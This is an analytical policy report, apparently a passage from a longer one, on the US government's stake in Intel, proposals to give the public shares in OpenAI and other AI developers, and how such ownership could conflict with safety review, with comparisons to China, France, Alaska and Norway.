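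Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch might later declare the deal unauthorised or void. It had sold the government shares below the market price, which diluted its other shareholders. Intel also warned that foreign authorities might apply their subsidy laws to it because the US government partly owns it, and that other governments that give it grants might ask for shares too. It earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States. Intel described the conflict of interest directly, warning that the government's stake, combined with its "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect Intel, could deter other companies from merging or partnering with it.

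### The value of the stake and the case for it

The 433 million shares were worth close to $25 billion at the closing price on 27 November 2026, according to TechSpot. That is a paper gain of about $16 billion, although some of the Secure Enclave shares may still be in escrow. The shares had been worth about $36 billion in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). In August, Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) put the return at 375%, which implies a value of about $42 billion. In late October the shares had their largest one-day fall since 1974. By 2 December they were 58% below their highest price of the past year, according to Moadel's *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (2026).

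Lutnick defends the deal by arguing that taxpayers should share in the success of a company they subsidise. "We think America should get the benefit of the bargain," he said, as Fortune (2025) reported. The previous administration had promised the money as a grant, so on this view any return is a bonus. The argument is good on financial grounds, though a profit was never certain, and the government lost roughly $10 billion on its shares in General Motors. Its weakness is that Congress passed the CHIPS Act to get factories built, and Commerce gave up conditions that served this purpose in return for shares whose price depends on many other things.

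Defenders also point to the limits on the government's voting, which make it harder for officials to run Intel through shareholder meetings. These limits do not reduce the financial conflict, because the government gains from a higher share price whether or not it votes. They also leave the government without the inside knowledge that can make an owner a better regulator.

### One department in several roles

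The Commerce Department, headed by Howard Lutnick, owns the shares and administers the CHIPS Act. In March 2025 Trump put the CHIPS programme under a new Commerce office, the US Investment Accelerator, and told it to negotiate better deals than the previous administration had. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues export licences and conducts the investigations that precede national security tariffs. CAISI, the centre that tests frontier AI models, is also part of Commerce.

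The conflict is most direct in export licensing. The government is Intel's largest shareholder and loses about $1 billion on paper for each $10 billion fall in the company's market value, so a licence refusal that hurts Intel's foreign sales also lowers the value of the government's stake. The stake could also make the Commerce Department too strict with Intel's competitors. Refusing a licence to AMD, which competes with Intel in processors, might help Intel. Tariffs on foreign-made chips can also push customers towards Intel's American factories.

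Intel is not a leading developer of frontier models, and a bad test result for another company's model would probably have little effect on Intel's shares. The stake therefore gives the Commerce Department little reason to interfere with CAISI's tests. The department would have much more reason if it also held shares in the AI developers, as OpenAI has reportedly proposed.

### Promoting Intel and regulating it

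Officials have openly helped Intel find business. During the August 2025 talks, Shapiro told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Lutnick has reportedly called technology companies to urge them to use Intel. On 18 June 2026 Trump said that Apple had agreed to buy chips from Intel, and Intel's shares rose (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*). His statement therefore increased the value of the government's stake.

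Intel's management also consults Lutnick on matters that a shareholder with so few formal rights would not normally decide. Tan called him before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, which Intel later raised to $20 billion. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the government chose not to buy any of the new shares but that Lutnick approved of the plan, even though the sale would reduce the government's percentage of the company.

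Promoting Intel is not the same as regulating it leniently. Governments often promote domestic companies, and the US government favoured Intel long before it owned any shares. President Biden praised Intel's planned Ohio factory in his 2022 State of the Union address, and Intel became the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act. The government's wish to have advanced chips made in the United States is enough to explain most of the promotion.

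Officials who promote Intel can still put pressure on the companies they approach. Nvidia and AMD need export licences from Lutnick's department, and Apple imports most of what it sells, so its costs depend on tariffs. Executives at such companies may find it hard to treat a request from Lutnick as an ordinary sales pitch, even if he never mentions licences or tariffs. There is no public evidence that he or any other official has made a threat or promise about either to a potential Intel customer.

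No one appears to have documented a licence, tariff ruling or enforcement decision that favoured Intel because of the stake. The Commerce Department keeps individual licensing decisions confidential, so outsiders would struggle to compare Intel's treatment with its competitors'.

The closest thing to a favour is in the deal itself, in which Commerce agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the factory grant as discharged, as far as the law allowed. Five days later the two sides signed an amendment to the grant agreement, according to a second filing by Intel (2025). Commerce thus gave up its power to withhold money if construction fell behind, just as it became a shareholder. It may now prefer Intel to delay a factory that has too few customers, whereas the administrator of a factory subsidy would want it finished. The waiver does not meet the definition of regulatory bias, because Intel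 gave shares in exchange for it as part of the purchase.

### The other stakes

The administration's 30 or so announced investments reportedly came to $26.7 billion by mid-2026, which would make Intel about a third of the total. They include quantum computing companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* also lists Westinghouse, which designs nuclear reactors that a federal agency has to license, and little-known producers of rare earths and other critical minerals. The government holds a golden share in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. It obtained the share in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel.

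More deals are likely. In 2026 the Defense Department set up an Economic Defense Unit, nicknamed "Deal Team Six", to find and make investments of up to $200 billion. The former official thinks that public shareholdings can be useful where private investors leave a gap in defence supplies. For example, the United States was the main producer of rare earth magnets in the 1990s but now depends on China for them. The criticism is that the administration has disclosed little about how it structures the deals, and that without clear rules they invite favouritism and political patronage.

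### The lawsuit and the missing rules

Congress has explicitly allowed a few agencies to buy shares, including the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad. The central question in the lawsuit that Richard Paisner filed in March 2026 is whether the CHIPS Act allows the Commerce Department to do so. Paisner is suing Lutnick, the department and Intel's directors on Intel's behalf, and wants the court to cancel the government's shares.

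Paisner argues that no law authorises the purchase, which would make the contract void, and that the directors gave in to extortion. The complaint also accuses the directors of benefiting from the voting agreement, because it adds 9.9% of the votes to whatever they recommend. The agreement protects Intel from political control but also protects its directors from other shareholders, a problem that non-voting shares would have avoided.

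Paisner also questions the advice the board received. The complaint alleges that Skadden, Intel's law firm on the deal, had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work five months earlier. Law360's *Dems Press Skadden On Trump Pro Bono Pact, Intel Deal Work* reports that a group of Democrats has demanded details of that arrangement, citing allegations that the firm advised both Intel and the Commerce Department.

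Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly permits the arrangement. The Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware state court to federal court in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. On 21 May, both sets of defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The next hearing is on 10 December 2026.

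Congress could settle whether the government has the authority to make future deals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Congress had until 30 September 2026 to renew the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, and was considering an amendment that would let the president take equity stakes under it. Such an amendment would make the purchases lawful, but the government would still regulate companies it partly owns. The article therefore urges Congress to define when the government may buy shares and to outlaw conflicts of interest.

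The simplest way to separate the government's shareholding in Intel from its regulation of the company would be to have someone outside the Commerce Department manage the shares. The contract seems to prevent this, because it allows the department to transfer the shares only through broad public offerings. But it also lets Commerce amend the terms without Intel's consent to comply with new federal law, so Congress could probably order the transfer.

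## Proposals to give the US public shares in OpenAI and other AI developers

Nvidia and Intel sell chips, but in 2026 politicians and AI companies also discussed giving the public shares in the developers of frontier models. At the same time, the government was starting to review those models before release. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund and reportedly offered 5% of its stock. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote a bill that would take half of every large AI company. Anthropic raised the possibility of taxing the sector and giving the money to people who lose their jobs.

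### OpenAI's fund and its offer of shares

OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper recommended a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund could hold long-term assets in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI. The paper left open where the first money would come from and described all its ideas as "early and exploratory".

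The offer of shares is more specific, but accounts of it come from anonymous sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the idea to President Trump in early 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in spring 2026, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns might fund a dividend to every American household. On 2 July the Financial Times put the proposed stake at 5%, Reuters reported. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5%, with no taxpayer money involved.

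OpenAI wants the other leading American developers to hand over the same percentage. The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil money. According to Axios, they could instead go into "Trump accounts", the investment accounts that the government has begun opening for children. None of these reports specifies who would vote the shares.

The offer would create a sharper conflict of interest than the fund proposed in the April paper. That fund could buy anything, so it would not need to own much of any one AI developer, whereas the offer's fund would start out owning only companies whose models the government reviews.

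The legal route is also unclear. The Commerce Department got its Intel shares by converting a CHIPS Act grant, and OpenAI has no comparable grant. The Treasury can already accept gifts, so a company could probably donate stock without a new law. Paying the income to households is harder, because the Constitution forbids spending Treasury money that Congress has not appropriated. Axios expects a deal would need an act of Congress.

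### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan on 2 June 2026 and released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. The bill would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares, but together they would own half the company instead of all of it.

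The government would receive the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, so founders could not keep a class with extra votes to themselves. Whenever the company later issued shares to employees or investors, it would have to issue matching shares to the fund. A company that underpaid would owe 60%.

The bill covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, large data centres, advanced robotics, and the chips used in AI data centres, so it would apply to Nvidia. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split them off, under Federal Trade Commission supervision. Alphabet, for instance, would have to separate its AI business from the rest of Google, though the boundary between the two is hard to draw.

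A trust fund in the Treasury would hold the shares, and a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them. The president would choose the members from lists provided by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Members could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company in the two years before their term or the five years after it. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection might not last, because the Supreme Court has been cutting back Congress's power to limit whom a president may fire.

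The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not the highest possible return. The commission would also place as many directors on each board as its shares allowed. Those directors could pursue the same goals even when this hurt the company, and they would be protected from lawsuits for doing so. Half the votes would let the commission block anything that needs a majority of shareholders. If its directors also had enough seats, they could stop a company from releasing a model, which the government's voluntary review cannot do.

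The bill is weaker on where the cash would come from. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing, but Congress would have to approve the spending. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the payments could start at more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right, because 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of about 340 million Americans.

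But the bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. The cash would then have to come from dividends, and many AI developers have no profits to distribute. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A commission under pressure to fund the payments might push the profitable companies for cash, and it would then have a financial motive that is not among its official goals.

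### Anthropic's taxes and accounts

Anthropic has listed a "digital dividend" as an option but has not advocated it, although news reports often treat it as a rival proposal. Anthropic's (2026) policy framework, published in June, includes digital dividends, funded by taxes on the digital sector, among the possible responses to unemployment above its historical peaks. The framework does not include a tax rate, and Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for such a crisis. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an essay at the same time that the government could pay for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

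Sanders's bill attributes a proposal for a sovereign wealth fund to Anthropic. The words it quotes match Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). That document collects ideas largely from outside experts and includes a note that they are not necessarily the company's own positions.

A digital dividend would be funded by a tax, so the government would own no shares and have no reason to prefer one developer to another. It could still become very dependent on the tax, because the dividend is meant for a time when millions of people can't find work and live on the payments. If the tax falls on AI use, any restriction that reduces AI use also reduces the money for those people. The same framework supports rules to slow job losses if unemployment reaches about 10% and the economy cannot adapt. A government might therefore need to slow AI to protect jobs while also needing more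 AI use to fund payments to people who had already lost theirs.

Anthropic's firmer proposal is to give every working-age American a personal investment account, starting with young adults and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Policymakers could fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies. Because the account holders would own the assets, the treasury would lose little if AI stocks fell, but voters would lose some of their savings.

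| Design | Who holds the shares | Who votes them | Who gets the income | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported offer | A public fund, or individual accounts | Not settled | Households | Probably an act of Congress |
| Sanders's bill | A trust fund in the Treasury | A seven-member commission | The public, through payments and services | The bill, plus an appropriation each year |
| Anthropic's digital dividend | Nobody, because it is a tax | Nobody | People who receive the payments | A tax law |
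| Anthropic's accounts | Account holders | Not settled | Account holders | An expansion of the existing accounts |

### What the government was deciding that summer

Trump issued his order on pre-release review on 2 June, the day Sanders announced his plan. According to Lichtenberg, Trump had declined to sign a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public partners in "this revolution". On 10 June he told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public.

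Two days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the requirement. That Monday, the Defense Department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since their dispute over military use. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June. The report of OpenAI's 5% offer appeared on 2 July, and GPT-5.6 received clearance within days.

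Lutnick signed the order against Anthropic and had also discussed the stake with Altman, as had Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. That is a conflict of interest even though no shares had changed hands, because an official who hopes to announce a deal has a reason to keep the other side willing to agree.

The dates give little support to the idea that OpenAI won clearance for GPT-5.6 by offering the government a stake. Altman had been suggesting a stake for more than a year before there was any review. Anthropic was not discussing shares with the administration in early June, according to NOTUS, yet the government cleared its models before GPT-5.6. If clearance had depended on offering shares, Anthropic should have waited longer. An investor in both companies did tell Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. That may be right about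 OpenAI's motive, but it is not evidence that officials responded to the offer.

### What a safety hold would cost the fund

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If the government held back a model for safety reasons and OpenAI's valuation fell by 10%, its shareholders would lose $85.2 billion in total, including $4.26 billion lost by the public fund.

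The 10% is an assumption. A two-week delay, like the one for GPT-5.6, would probably cost much less, while a hold that led investors to expect many more could cost more. If the shareholders' loss is the whole cost of the hold and officials count the fund's part of it twice, the harm needed to justify the hold rises from $85.2 billion to $89.5 billion. It would rise to $127.8 billion if the fund owned half of OpenAI, as Sanders proposes.

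The next table shows what happens if every company in the fund loses 10% of its value, assuming the fund pays out 5% of its value each year to 340 million people. It uses investors' May valuation of Anthropic, $965 billion.

| Fund | Value | Loss | Cut in the yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $4.26 billion | $0.63 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic | $90.9 billion | $9.1 billion | $1.34 |
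| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $700 billion | $103 |

Spreading the fund over several developers would reduce its losses from some regulatory decisions and increase them from others. If the government held back only OpenAI's model, some customers would move to Anthropic. If Anthropic gained half of the value that OpenAI lost, a fund with 5% of both companies would lose $2.13 billion instead of $4.26 billion. But a rule that delayed both companies' models would cost the fund up to $9.1 billion.

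A broadly diversified fund would lose far less from a fall in OpenAI's value. If OpenAI made up 1% of a $42.6 billion portfolio, the same 10% fall would cost the fund $42.6 million. The fund would also own banks, power companies and retailers that a serious AI accident could damage, so a cautious release might even protect its value. The proposal in OpenAI's April paper is close to this design. The government could also use the reported offer to create such a fund, by selling the donated shares over a few years once OpenAI is listed and buying a broad index with the proceeds.

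### Who would feel the loss

A loss of $4.26 billion is less than a tenth of a percent of annual federal revenue, and it would not affect most of the officials involved in a safety hold. The director of the National Security Agency, who decides which models the review covers, and the testers at the Commerce Department do not have budgets that depend on OpenAI's shares. The loss would affect the fund's managers, but they would not decide when a model comes out.

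The Treasury could have a more direct conflict of interest, because it helps run the pre-release review and might also hold the shares. The president is probably the most exposed to a fall in the shares' value, though the risk to him is political. Trump has already treated the rise in Intel's stock as a personal success, and his administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A president who had promised every household a share in AI would find it hard to explain why his own government had reduced its value.

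That pressure will grow if the companies go public. The Financial Express reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock market listings, and that OpenAI was aiming for a value of up to $1 trillion. Until they list, new valuations come mostly from funding rounds months apart, so nobody can look at a share price to see what a two-week delay costs.

Voters would hardly notice a 63-cent drop in their payment, but they would notice a drop of $103. Alaska's oil dividend has been a central issue in the state's elections for governor since 2016, when the governor at the time cut it roughly in half. The Sanders fund would therefore put much more popular pressure on regulators than a 5% stake, even though its commission's goals would include safety and the 5% fund's might not.

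### The dispute over public ownership

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told NOTUS that a government that owns shares in AI companies might regulate them less strictly, since strict safety rules could lower the shares' value. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, expects that in deals like Intel's, officials will focus on making the investment pay off and neglect the public interest. Chilson's argument is a little weaker for donated shares, since the government would have no money to recover, but Purser's applies to any stake, whatever the government paid for it.

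The size of the stake matters more to the objection from David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI. He wrote in June that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to Chinese-style social control. Unlike Purser, who fears that the state would be too gentle with AI companies, Sacks fears that it would have too much power over them. His objection is strong against a commission with half the votes at every large developer, but much weaker against a 5% stake without votes. Still, the Intel case suggests that officials who also control licences and tariffs can influence a company without using any votes.

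Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, wants the government to take a 50% stake, with the shares going to American citizens. He dismissed smaller offers as "tip money". If citizens owned the shares directly, a safety hold would not hurt the government's own finances, but tens of millions of small shareholders might object to one.

Other supporters want public ownership without government control. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. Companies would pay it in stock, and Bearer-Friend has said that the government would not get a controlling stake. The method suits companies that have valuable shares but no profits to tax. It also has an advantage over OpenAI's offer, because a company can time a gift to coincide with a government decision it wants,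 but not a tax that the law imposes on everyone.

Removing the public's voting rights would answer Sacks's objection but would not solve the problem Purser raised. It would also give up the main safety benefit that ownership could bring, which is a say in the company's decisions. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, defends Sanders's plan in an essay, arguing that board seats would let the public block harmful decisions as well as collect money.

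Sanders wants the public to own AI companies partly so that it can "slow [AI] down". In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause the development of advanced AI, according to the magazine Reason. Such a law would surely reduce the value of his proposed fund, so a politician can support public ownership of AI companies and still want to regulate them strictly.

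But future presidents would choose the commissioners who run the fund, and future Congresses would get used to spending up to $350 billion a year. Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. As the owner of half of each company, it would bear half of any fall in the company's value.

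Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that giving the US public a stake in AI companies could ease investors' worries about American regulation before the companies list their shares. Investors might expect the rules to become more predictable, but they might also expect them to become softer, which is what Purser fears. Bandyopadhyay added that other countries could demand similar stakes in return for access to their markets.

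### Alaska and Norway as models

According to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, the Alaska Permanent Fund has collected part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and now holds about $91 billion. It invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Alaskans have received a yearly dividend from the fund since 1982. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. The fund also pays for much of the state budget.

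A separate state corporation manages the money. The governor appoints all six of its trustees, including two cabinet members, so the corporation is not very independent of politics. The state constitution provides firmer protection by allowing the legislature to spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is more than twenty times as large, at about $2 trillion, and owns on average around 1.5% of the world's listed companies. The finance ministry sets its overall strategy under rules approved by parliament. Norway's central bank manages the fund and picks individual investments without asking ministers. The fund may own no more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares, and the government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year.

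Norway's oil fund may invest only outside Norway. The rule exists mainly to keep oil money from overheating the country's small economy, but it also means that Norwegian agencies rarely regulate the companies in which the fund invests. A US fund with the same rule could not own shares in OpenAI.

Even so, the holdings have affected Norwegian policy. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules for dropping companies, pending a review. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology firms. The government preferred to change the rules because those companies had become so important to the fund's returns.

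OpenAI's proposed fund would pay people much as Alaska's does, but it would keep shares in the regulated companies themselves, whereas Alaska invests its oil money in a broad portfolio. The safeguards in Alaska and Norway stop politicians from raiding the funds or steering their investments. An American AI fund would need those rules, and it would also need to protect safety reviewers from pressure by anyone who wanted the fund to do well. Independent managers cannot shield reviewers from that pressure. Selling the AI shares would protect them better, and so would a law that gave the release decision to officials whom the White House could not easily overrule.

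### Where the proposals stand

Press accounts of OpenAI's talks with the administration date from June and July 2026, and no agreement appears to have followed by early December. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support government ownership of AI stock. Schena notes, however, that the administration has made little progress on the national wealth fund that Trump first suggested in February 2025. Without such a fund, income from any AI shares would go to the government without being set aside for a particular purpose. In August OpenAI awarded grants to 14 outside projects to develop and test policy ideas, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

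Anthropic made its own share filing public on 26 October. In it, the company warns investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (reported by Stanciuc, 2026, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also lists the Pentagon as a risk (reported by Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company with those worries might see a government shareholder as protection or as another source of pressure.

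Some of the interest has moved to ordinary taxes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. In October, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) listed public ownership as just one of 34 options.

In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. But Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

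## State investment in AI developers in China, France and Britain

The US government has only discussed owning shares in frontier AI developers, but public bodies in China, France and Britain already own parts of AI companies. All three governments also want a strong domestic AI industry, which could by itself explain any leniency towards these companies.

### China as investor, regulator and customer

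Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, studied 15 companies that China's science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. The two legal scholars searched company documents and government announcements for state shareholdings as of December 2024. They found none in ten of the companies. The other five were:

| Company | Main business | State's share |
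|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Surveillance cameras | 41.6% |
| Yitu | Facial recognition | 23.72% |
| Ping An | Insurance and finance | 13.43% |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | 13.25% |
| Qihoo 360 | Internet security | 0.56% |

The average for all 15 is 6.17%, or 3.6% without Hikvision. Cheng and Lim conclude that the state is usually a non-controlling shareholder. They describe iFlytek and Ping An as state-controlled in one place but not in another, though this affects only two of the 15. A bigger limitation is that the list is old and leaves out newer developers such as DeepSeek. The figures also cover only parent companies, so they exclude small state holdings in subsidiaries.

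A minority shareholder can influence a company. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, held about 12% of iFlytek in 2021 and can nominate a member of the committee that advises iFlytek's board on strategy. Where the state owns no shares, company founders often hold political positions. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, used his seat in China's top advisory body to propose policies that would speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, a business in which Baidu had invested heavily.

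China's local governments do much of the regulating, and local officials' careers depend partly on growth and new technology in their area. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for developing and training AI models. Some local governments also relax the rules. In 2022 Wuhan became one of the first cities to let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on liability for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of them by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian in Wuhan. Shaanxi province let the online retailer JD.com test delivery drones in 2017, well before national approval. Cheng and Lim found no state shares in Baidu or JD.com, so a shareholding cannot explain either decision.

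The Chinese state is also a large customer of AI companies, and earlier research suggested that its contracts benefit them by giving them access to surveillance data. The contracts that Cheng and Lim read don't support this. One requires Yitu to give the railway police the source code of a facial recognition system and to delete the data afterwards. Another makes Huawei pay 30% of the contract's value if it fails to return or destroy a provincial government's data. The state owned nearly a quarter of Yitu and none of Huawei, yet neither contract lets the company keep the data. Two contracts are a small sample, though, and Cheng and Lim accept that officials might share data informally.

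### Golden shares in Chinese internet companies

A Chinese golden share is typically a 1% stake in a subsidiary, held by a state body that also gets a seat on the board. The state has used these shares, officially called "special management shares", in private news and content companies since about 2015.

The best-documented example is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. In April 2021 a state-owned company registered a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology (Yang and Goh, 2021). This subsidiary holds licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. According to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021), three state bodies own the shareholder: the national broadcaster, the Beijing city government's investment arm and a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

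The Financial Times obtained the subsidiary's charter and bylaws and described them in a report reprinted by NZ Herald. The state's shareholder names one of the three directors. Its first choice was Wu Shugang, who had headed the CAC division that supervises online commentary. He could vote on strategy, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors could outvote him on some of these matters, but they needed his approval to appoint or dismiss the chief editor, who is in charge of censorship. He could also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair.

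The state paid 2 million yuan (about $310,000) for these rights. At that price, the whole subsidiary would be worth roughly $31 million, although its licences cover two of China's most popular apps. The purchase therefore looks much more like a way to gain control than an investment, and the possible income from a 1% stake gives the CAC little reason to be lenient. But if Douyin published something illegal, the CAC would have to investigate an editor whom its own former official had approved.

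### Support and restraint in China

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, also restrict the companies that the state supports. They require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

The CAC's stricter first draft, in April 2023, would have required a chatbot's answers to be true and accurate. Six other bodies, including the industry ministry and the economic planning agency, joined the CAC in issuing the final version. Under that version, developers need only take effective steps to improve accuracy, and systems not offered to the public are exempt. The change suggests that the wish for growth influenced the rules, but it helped every developer, whether or not the state owned a stake in it.

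The first approvals also show no clear advantage for companies with a golden share. On 31 August 2023, ByteDance was among the first companies allowed to open a chatbot to the public, but so were Baidu and the facial recognition company SenseTime, neither of which had a state shareholder in Cheng and Lim's data. Alibaba opened its chatbot about two weeks later, even though a CAC fund had bought 1% of one of its subsidiaries that January. These are only four companies, and they may have applied at different times or needed different changes.

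The evidence shows that the Chinese government is strict about political content and often lenient about other risks. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party threatens the people who write the rules more than a driverless taxi does, because the taxi mainly endangers pedestrians. This fits the earlier point that a government will be stricter when more of the harm would fall on itself, although here the government fears losing political power rather than money.

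### France's stake in Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the best-known developer of large AI models in the European Union. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, invested in Mistral's first funding round in June 2023, which raised about €100 million in total, and in its second that December. The bank has kept confidential how much it invested, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*.

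Bpifrance invested again in September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). An investor profile by Tech.eu (2026) lists three Mistral rounds that included Bpifrance by August 2026. Those rounds raised €2.5 billion from all investors combined, so the size of the bank's stake is not public. At the 2025 valuation, each 1% of Mistral was worth €117 million.

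The French state has since also become Mistral's business partner and customer. In May 2025 MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and NVIDIA announced a joint venture for a data centre campus near Paris that should eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts of power (*MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). Caisse des Dépôts, the public financial group that includes Bpifrance, has arranged to buy Mistral products through two IT companies. The contract could be worth up to €140 million over four years, according to ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026).

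### The AI Act negotiations of November 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add binding duties to the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November, when the negotiations were nearly over. In a joint paper they argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models. Under their proposal, developers would follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, and would at first face no penalties for breaking a code.

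The negotiators agreed on binding duties anyway, late on 8 December. Under the final law, every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build products with the model, but most open-source models are exempt from these two duties. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in Sanders's bill.

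The three governments won some concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the open-source exemption suited Mistral, which was then giving away its main models. Those models were also well below the threshold for systemic risk.

The stake explains little of France's position. In November 2023 Bpifrance had completed only its first investment in Mistral, as one of many investors in a round of about €100 million. It probably had at most tens of millions of euros at risk, a negligible sum for the French state. Germany and Italy signed the same paper, and neither is known to have owned any of Mistral. Bpifrance may already have been planning its second investment, which would have given it a reason to care about the outcome, but there is no public evidence that the bank influenced the French negotiators.

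The wish for a national champion is a better explanation. Days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was going to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent. Germany also had a start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha, which had just announced a funding round of about $500 million. Italy had no comparable developer, so its support may have come from a broader worry that strict rules would hurt European companies that use AI.

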